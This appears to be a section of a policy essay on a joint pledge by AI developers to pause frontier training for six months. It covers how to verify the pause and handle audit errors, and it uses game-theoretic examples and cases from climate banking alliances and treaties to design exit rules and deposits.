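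### Looking for a hidden training run

To check a pause, the auditor has to establish that the paused training isn't happening on any of a company's computers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would stop a forbidden run or make it traceable. Chips could stop after a set amount of computation, need a renewable licence to operate, or connect only to a fixed group of other chips. A registry would track chips from the factory to the user, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers. Governments would support these measures with export and production controls.

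Al Ramiah and colleagues compare a hardware limit to tax that an employer withholds from wages, and an inspection to a later tax audit. They admit that some of the mechanisms, particularly the changes to hardware, are not ready. A pledge signed next spring would therefore have to rely on inspections.

Sampling could make those audits manageable. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of its runs. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's law, would take about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips six months if each worked at 40% of its peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is 1.6% of the chips at a company with a million of them. An inspector who checked 100 chips at random would have about an 80% chance of picking at least one used in the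 run, and checking 300 would raise the chance to 99%.

This calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list of chips and that nobody can fake the snapshots. A run on capacity an affiliate had rented abroad could not appear in the sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, recommends overlapping methods for this reason, including monitoring devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers. It also found that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

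Outside observation is of limited help in checking whether a company has paused training. Satellite images can show a new data centre, and electricity use can show that it is busy, but a company that pauses training will probably keep the machines busy serving customers. Even an auditor with access to the computing records may have trouble distinguishing the two uses, because much of reinforcement learning consists of the model producing answers, as it does for customers, before those answers are used to update it.

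A developer can also make progress without breaking a limit on training runs, by dividing the work into runs that each stay below the limit or by using small experiments to find more efficient methods. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a rough estimate from 2024, developers would need about 40% less of it by the end of a six-month pause. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit over time, based on how much computation new models need to reach the same test scores. That suits a permanent regime, but a signatory to a six-month contract would want to know the limit before signing.

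### When the holder or the auditor gets it wrong

A declaration can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the holder counts four signatures, but one came from a subsidiary that had no power to bind its parent. Three developers then pause without the fourth they were promised. If three are too few to make anyone safer, each loses 4 over the full six months. They can resume once the mistake is found, so if that takes a month, each loses about 0.7.

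If the holder instead rejects a valid fourth signature, the five developers together miss out on a gain of 34. This mistake is harder to undo, because within days the companies may have started training runs and the sponsor may have paid the bonuses. The terms should bar the signatories from starting new runs, and the holder from paying bonuses, for a week after either result. A week is one twenty-sixth of the pause and reduces a developer's payoff by about 0.15.

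The organiser shouldn't decide objections, because it wants the pledge to succeed, and neither should the sponsor, because it must pay bonuses only if the pledge fails. A company that signed for the bonus, wrongly expecting too few rivals to join, would have a reason to look for a defect in any signature, including its own, to avoid the pause. The published terms could name three arbitrators before signing opens, including one who understands data centres, and give them the same week to reach a final decision. The terms could also bar companies from challenging their own signatures.

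Mistakes about compliance are likely to be more common. Suppose the auditor checks four honest signatories every month for six months, and each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm. The auditor then has about a 38% chance of wrongly accusing somebody before the pledge ends. If it must confirm a breach with a second, independent check before announcing it, the chance falls to about 1%, but a real cheater gains time during the second check.

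The evidence may also be poor. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One said the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

An auditor should report one of three findings on each company every month: it has complied, it hasn't, or the auditor can't tell. That would give rivals the compliance information they need without revealing anyone's product plans. If the auditor can't tell, the company could have two weeks to produce the missing records, and the arbitrators could then treat a failure to do so as a breach. Without such a rule, a company could avoid a finding of breach by withholding its records.

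## When a signatory leaves

A refund bonus gives signatories no reason to stay after the pledge triggers, because the sponsor then owes them nothing whether they stay or leave. The bonus may even make departures more likely, because developers that signed in the hope of collecting it have a reason to leave as soon as the pledge succeeds.

### One-time triggers and continuing thresholds

Suppose four of the five developers have signed, and each will gain 10 − 4 = 6 if all four complete the six months. On the first day, one considers leaving to resume training. If it leaves, the gain of 10 disappears, because three developers are too few to make anyone safer. Its head start is worth 15 if the other three stay bound, but only 5 if they can resume at once.

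Under a *one-time trigger*, the remaining signatories' duties continue even if others later leave. The developer gets 15 by leaving and 6 by staying, so it leaves unless it would lose a deposit of more than 9. The three that remain each lose 4 and get nothing in return.

A deposit that is too small can be worse for the other three developers than no deposit. If leaving were free, they would follow the first developer out and save most of the 4 that complying costs. With a deposit of 6, the first developer still leaves, because it gains 3 even after forfeiting the deposit. But the others stay, because forfeiting 6 would cost them more than complying (assuming a second developer to leave gains no head start).

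Under a *continuing threshold*, the duties lapse whenever membership falls below four. The same developer would get 5 by leaving and 6 by staying, so it stays even without a deposit. This rule also makes the pledge safer to sign. With a signing cost of 0.5, a developer should refuse a pledge with a one-time trigger if it thinks the risk of a rival leaving at the start is above 55%. With a continuing threshold, it can accept a risk of up to about 92%, because it loses only the signing cost if the pledge collapses immediately.

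The drawback is that any exit ends the pledge, and each developer gains only 1 more by staying than by leaving, even if all its rivals stay. If the compliance cost of 4 stands for the earlier estimate of $28 billion for a six-month delay, that gain is worth $7 billion. A developer gets a certain 5 if it leaves now and nothing if a rival leaves first, so staying is the better choice only if it is at least 83% sure that no rival will leave. If its three rivals decide independently, it must be about 94% confident in each, whereas it needed only 54% confidence in each rival when all five developers had to sign. Companies may therefore trust one another enough to sign but not enough to stay, and a rumour of one exit could start an *unraveling*, in which each departure gives the remaining signatories a reason to leave.

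### A fifth member in reserve

Now suppose all five developers sign but the threshold is still four. The spare member removes the reason to stay, because the pledge continues under either rule if one developer leaves. The developer that leaves gains 15 from its head start and keeps the 10 from a safer industry, for a total of 25. Only a deposit of more than 19 would keep it in the pledge. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for projects that need a minimum total contribution. In their model, nobody contributes unless the project would fail without their contribution.

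The pledge can lose one developer and continue. After that, each of the remaining four is pivotal again, and the continuing threshold gives them the same reason to stay as before. If two developers try to leave on the same day, the pledge ends.

The organiser could set the continuing threshold at the number that signed. If five sign, all five must stay, and a company that leaves gets 5 instead of 25. But then a bankruptcy or a court order against one company would also end the pledge, whereas a spare member would have let it continue. A clause could release everyone if a company chooses to leave, but continue the pledge with four if a company has to leave. The arbitrators would have to decide whether an exit was voluntary, and a company that wanted to leave might welcome a lawsuit that appeared to force it out.

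### How the banks left

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance is a recent case of large competitors leaving a joint pledge one after another. It began in April 2021 with 43 banks, which promised to cut the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. Before the departures, it had 145 members holding 41% of the world's banking assets, according to UNEP FI, the United Nations body that served as its secretariat.

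The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had no threshold. Each bank's duties began when it signed and continued whatever the others did, much as they would once a threshold that is checked only once had been met. Leaving was easy, since banks had no deposit to lose. The alliance's *Governance arrangements* (2023) asked a departing bank for a week's notice, after which the alliance would remove the bank's name from a public list.

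Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. An unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Goldman Decides to Leave World’s Top Climate Alliance for Banks* (2024) attributed the decision mainly to mandatory reporting rules, such as the European Union's. The bank gave no explicit reason, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs quits global climate coalition for banks* (2024). Wells Fargo left on 20 December, also without an explanation, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Says It’s Quitting Climate-Banking Group* (2024). Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley followed, then JPMorgan Chase on 7 January 2025. Canada's six largest banks had left by the end of that month, ESG Dive (2025) reports. ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks’ climate ambitions?* estimates that the American and Canadian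 exits reduced the members' total assets by 22%.

The remaining members then tried to save the alliance by loosening its rules. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* describes the rules they adopted in April 2025. The new text recommended that banks set targets instead of saying that they "shall", and it changed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C to "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5". The alliance's chair said that 90% of members supported the changes. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, called the new rules "watered down" and left the same day.

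The changes did not stop the departures. HSBC left in July, Barclays on 1 August and UBS on 7 August. On 27 August the alliance suspended its activities and asked its members to vote on ending membership altogether. They agreed, and it closed on 3 October, leaving its guidance online for any bank to use.

### What drove the banks out

American officials had put legal pressure on the alliance's members. Tennessee and 17 other states were investigating whether the six big American banks had broken antitrust or consumer protection laws, partly by joining the alliance. In March 2025 the states closed the case against Wells Fargo, which had left the alliance and abandoned its emissions targets. The Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti and Coalition Score Victory for Consumer Choice* (2025) says the investigation of the other five would continue because they had left the alliance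 but had not publicly dropped their goals.

Texas used a different law, which bars state bodies from contracting with companies that boycott the oil and gas industries. Once the banks had left, the Texas Attorney General closed his reviews of them, ending a threat to exclude them from municipal bond deals, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas AG After Leaving NZBA* (2025). The banks had therefore risked losing customers by staying, in addition to facing antitrust pressure. Leaving removed the threat to their business at once but did not end the antitrust investigation.

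The first wave of exits may not have been unraveling. The American banks faced the same officials and the same change of government, so they could have left within five weeks of one another even if none of them cared what the others did. The later European exits are better evidence of unraveling. Banking Dive quotes Barclays as saying that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) and the announcement by UBS (2025) also mention the departures of global peers, though both argue that the alliance had done its main job of helping banks to set targets. A bank that wanted to leave anyway could have used its peers' exits as an excuse.

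Share prices are evidence that doesn't depend on the banks' own explanations. Hartanto et al. studied 102 listed banks and found that on average a bank's shares did not move significantly when it announced its exit, but that several exits lowered the shares of banks that stayed. Investors seem to have thought that membership became more costly as the alliance lost credibility, which is the condition for unraveling. *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) found that founding members' shares fell by about 2% when they joined, while later signings had no significant effect. A 2% fall would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $26 billion, 200 times the 0.01% loss considered earlier as a possible cost of signing. But the banks' duties started immediately, so their 2% presumably includes the expected cost of complying.

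Complying probably did not burden the banks much. *Business as Usual*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, used European credit records to study banks with net-zero commitments. These banks did not reduce lending to the sectors they had promised to decarbonise or lend more to renewable energy projects, and their borrowers were no more likely to cut emissions. The estimates rule out even moderate effects. The banks that left may therefore have escaped political trouble more than any burden on their business. A developer that leaves a training pause would gain much more, so it would probably be more tempted to leave than the banks were.

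It also suggests why weakening the terms failed. The American complaints were about joining the alliance and having targets at all, and softer targets did not address either complaint. In the five-developer example, halving the duty would roughly halve the cost, the safety gain and the head start. Under a continuing threshold, staying would then be worth 3 and leaving 2.5, so the advantage of staying would shrink from 1 to 0.5. If officials threatened each signatory with a loss of 0.7 for staying, signatories would still be better off keeping the original pledge, but they would do better to leave the weaker one.

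The alliance's voting rule made its commitment easy to weaken, at least on paper. A change needed half of the members to vote and two-thirds of those voting to approve it, so a third of the members could pass it. Under the same rule, two of four developers could rewrite a safety pledge. The organiser should require every signatory's consent to changes, or treat a weaker text as a new pledge that needs new signatures.

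### Landmines and an outside threat

The 1997 Ottawa convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, took effect after 40 states had ratified it. That threshold applied only once, so a departure doesn't release the other members. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes the recent exits by Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

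Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states all border Russia, which never joined the Ottawa landmine convention. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly announced their decision to withdraw on 18 March 2025, the Baltic Sentinel reports, and Finland's government followed two weeks later. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs gave the "deteriorated security environment" as the reason in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*. The Baltic states' duties under the convention ended on 27 December after six months' notice, according to MAG, a mine-clearing charity, which expected Finland's to end on 10 January and Poland's on 20 February.

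These countries withdrew because they feared a state outside the treaty, not because other members had cheated or left. Four of them acted together, so none was exposed by going first. The treaty did not unravel. About 160 states remain in it, including Norway, which also borders Russia. A member in Africa or South America loses nothing when Estonia stockpiles mines.

Frontier developers are more like the five neighbours than the other 160 states, because they all face the same outsiders. If a Chinese company overtook them during the pause, several signatories might want to leave on the same day, however much they trusted one another. A pledge could release everyone if an outside developer scores above a stated level on an agreed test, so that no signatory would have to withdraw alone. This clause would give companies that regret signing a reason to exaggerate what outsiders can do, so the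 auditor should run the test.

The convention also limits withdrawal during war, when leaving is most tempting. If a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war is over. A six-month pledge couldn't copy the notice period, because nobody could leave before the pledge ended.

### A compact with a closed season

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an agreement among American states to give their presidential electors to whichever candidate wins the most votes nationwide. It applies only if the member states together hold at least 270 electoral votes, a majority. The states that have joined hold more than 200 but fewer than 270, so the compact has never taken effect.

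The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact has a continuing threshold, which its members must meet once for each election. The compact governs an election only if they hold at least 270 electoral votes on 20 July of that year. A state can normally withdraw at any time, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term doesn't take effect until the next president has qualified for office. States can therefore leave while nobody knows which party the rule will help, but not after polls or results have shown that it will make their preferred candidate lose.

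Developers could add this structure to the month-by-month pledge suggested earlier, with the holder counting the members on the first of each month. No member could leave between counts, and if fewer than four remained at the next count, all would be released together. This would also prevent a developer from leaving on the day it discovers a promising new training method. The compact is only a model for the wording, because no state has yet had to stay in when it wanted to leave, and lawyers disagree about whether a court would enforce the promise.

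### Comparing exit clauses

We can use the five-developer example to compare exit clauses if we assume that the value of the head start grows at a constant rate while the other signatories stay bound. The head start is worth 5 if they are released immediately and 15 if they stay bound for the full six months. The table shows the result when one of four signatories announces on the first day that it is leaving.

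| Exit rule | What the leaver gets | Deposit needed to hold it | What happens to the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time trigger | 15 | More than 9 | They stay bound and lose 4 each |
| One-time trigger with three months' notice | 5.5 | None | They stay bound unless they give notice too |
| Continuing threshold with automatic release | 5 | None | They go free at once |
| Continuing threshold with a month to find a replacement | 6.7 if nobody steps in | More than 0.7 | They lose 0.7 each if nobody steps in |
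| Graduated duties, with two more months for those who remain | 8.3 | More than 2.3 | They lose 1.3 each |

Notice periods work because the leaver has to keep complying for a while. With three months' notice under a one-time trigger, it bears half the cost (2) and gets half of the head start of 15 (7.5), so it ends up with 5.5 instead of 6. The others can also respond. If they give notice the next day, all four are released within a day of one another and the leaver gains almost nothing. The banks' single week of notice left little time for others to respond.

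A **replacement period** keeps the pledge in force while the organiser looks for another signatory. The three remaining signatories are bound during the search, which gives the leaver a head start. After about 18 days, that head start is worth more to the leaver than the 6 it would get by staying. If a replacement joins, the pledge continues for the full six months and the leaver gets up to 25, as it would with a fifth member in reserve. The organiser can reduce the harm by binding the leaver until the search ends.

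Under **graduated duties**, an exit shortens the remaining signatories' pause instead of ending it. This may preserve some of the benefit, at least where safety improves gradually. But each week they remain bound adds to the leaver's head start, so graduated duties need a larger deposit than automatic release does.

A short pledge could require a signatory to give a month's notice before leaving, and automatically release the others when it leaves. The developers would all resume the paused work on the same day, so the leaver would have no head start, and nobody would remain bound by a pledge that had failed.

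### What a deposit can do

In 2009 Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed a way to use deposits where no authority can punish free riders. Everyone is asked to pay a deposit before deciding whether to contribute. If anyone refuses, the others get their money back and have no further obligation. Otherwise, each participant gets the deposit back after making the promised contribution and forfeits it by failing to contribute. When the deposit is large enough, it is an equilibrium for everyone to pay it and then contribute. Nobody has to pursue a participant who breaks the promise, because the deposit was collected in advance.

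Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested refundable deposits in a laboratory in 2013 and found that the deposits could support cooperation without a strong outside enforcer. This is encouraging because experiments on refund bonuses leave out enforcement. But an experimenter can see at once who has contributed and return the right deposits, whereas an auditor may spend weeks working out whether a company has stopped training.

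Fligler's rule is that the forfeit should slightly exceed the largest gain from defecting. Under a one-time trigger, each of the four developers should therefore stand to lose just over 9, provided that a developer gains no more by leaving second than by leaving first. Fligler's contracts destroy the forfeit instead of giving it to the other parties. He proves that this protects cooperation against groups that defect together, even if their members can pay one another.

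The forfeit could go to the developers that kept their word, which may seem fairer. Under a one-time trigger, a forfeit of 12 shared among the three that remain would exactly cover their losses. Under a continuing threshold, the fourth developer's departure releases the other three from the pledge, so they lose almost nothing. Any forfeit above 18 would then give each of them more than the 6 from completing the pledge, and so a reason to provoke the fourth into leaving. Sending the money to a charity removes that incentive, although a court may still object to a forfeit far above any loss, as it may to agreed damages.

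On the earlier scale, a deposit of 9 comes to $63 billion, nearly half the cash Anthropic held at the end of September. Newly issued shares would be easier to hand over. Another advantage over cash is that the forfeited shares would be worth more if leaving the pledge made the company more valuable.

The holder needn't keep the whole deposit for six months. If the safety gain depends on finishing the pause and the head start shrinks in proportion to the time left, the deposit must exceed 9 on the first day, 5.8 after one month and 2.7 after two. After three months, a developer does better to finish than to leave, so the holder could return a deposit of 9.3 in three equal monthly parts. In practice the temptation to leave might not fall so smoothly, since a developer's plans can change when an outsider releases a better model.

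A sponsor could get the same effect by paying each developer a little over 9 for finishing, but it would spend more than 36 every time the pledge succeeded. If nobody leaves, a deposit costs the developers only the use of their money.

### Leaving without saying so

Exit clauses apply to companies that announce their departure. A developer that secretly resumes training gets the head start without releasing its rivals, so automatic release makes cheating more attractive than an open exit. Under a continuing threshold, a hidden breach leaves the developer better off than honest membership if it lasts more than about 18 days. With monthly reports and two weeks to produce missing records, discovery could take about six weeks. The head start would then be worth 7.5, so the deposit would have to exceed 1.5 even if the developer were certain to be caught, and 10.5 if it had an even chance of being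 caught.

A signatory can also stay on the list but change what its promise means. Anthropic revised its own policy in public, but a company in a joint pledge might quietly classify a new training run as maintenance of an old model. The terms could require the company to ask the arbitrators first and share their answer with the other signatories. If it went ahead without asking, the other signatories could treat it as having left the pledge.

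A signatory that is acquired may no longer control its models. If an outsider buys a signatory, the buyer should have to accept the pledge before the deal closes, and the holder should keep the deposit until the buyer accepts. The same rule should apply if a signatory sells its unfinished model or the chips it was using to train that model. If two signatories merge, nobody has resumed training, so the holder should still count them as two.

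Staff are harder to bind. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, argues that the people who build a lab's most capable models have the standing to resist a pause and the knowledge to speed up a rival if they leave. A lab that expects to lose them has a strong reason never to pause. The post suggests giving staff early warning, other projects to work on, or several years of paid leave. A commenter adds that a lab should pay its researchers mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, because a share of future profits gives them a reason to oppose one. Another commenter suggests assigning every employee a "pause role" in advance, such as a safety project to join.

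These measures would help, but they cost money just when the company's growth is slowing. The signatories couldn't promise not to hire one another's researchers, because American authorities can prosecute such agreements as crimes. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also does not enforce most contracts that stop people from working for a competitor.

Researchers could also leave to start a company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. The new company would not have signed the pledge or made a deposit. It would still need to raise billions of dollars and find chips before it could train a frontier model. That is difficult during a six-month pause and much easier during a two-year one.
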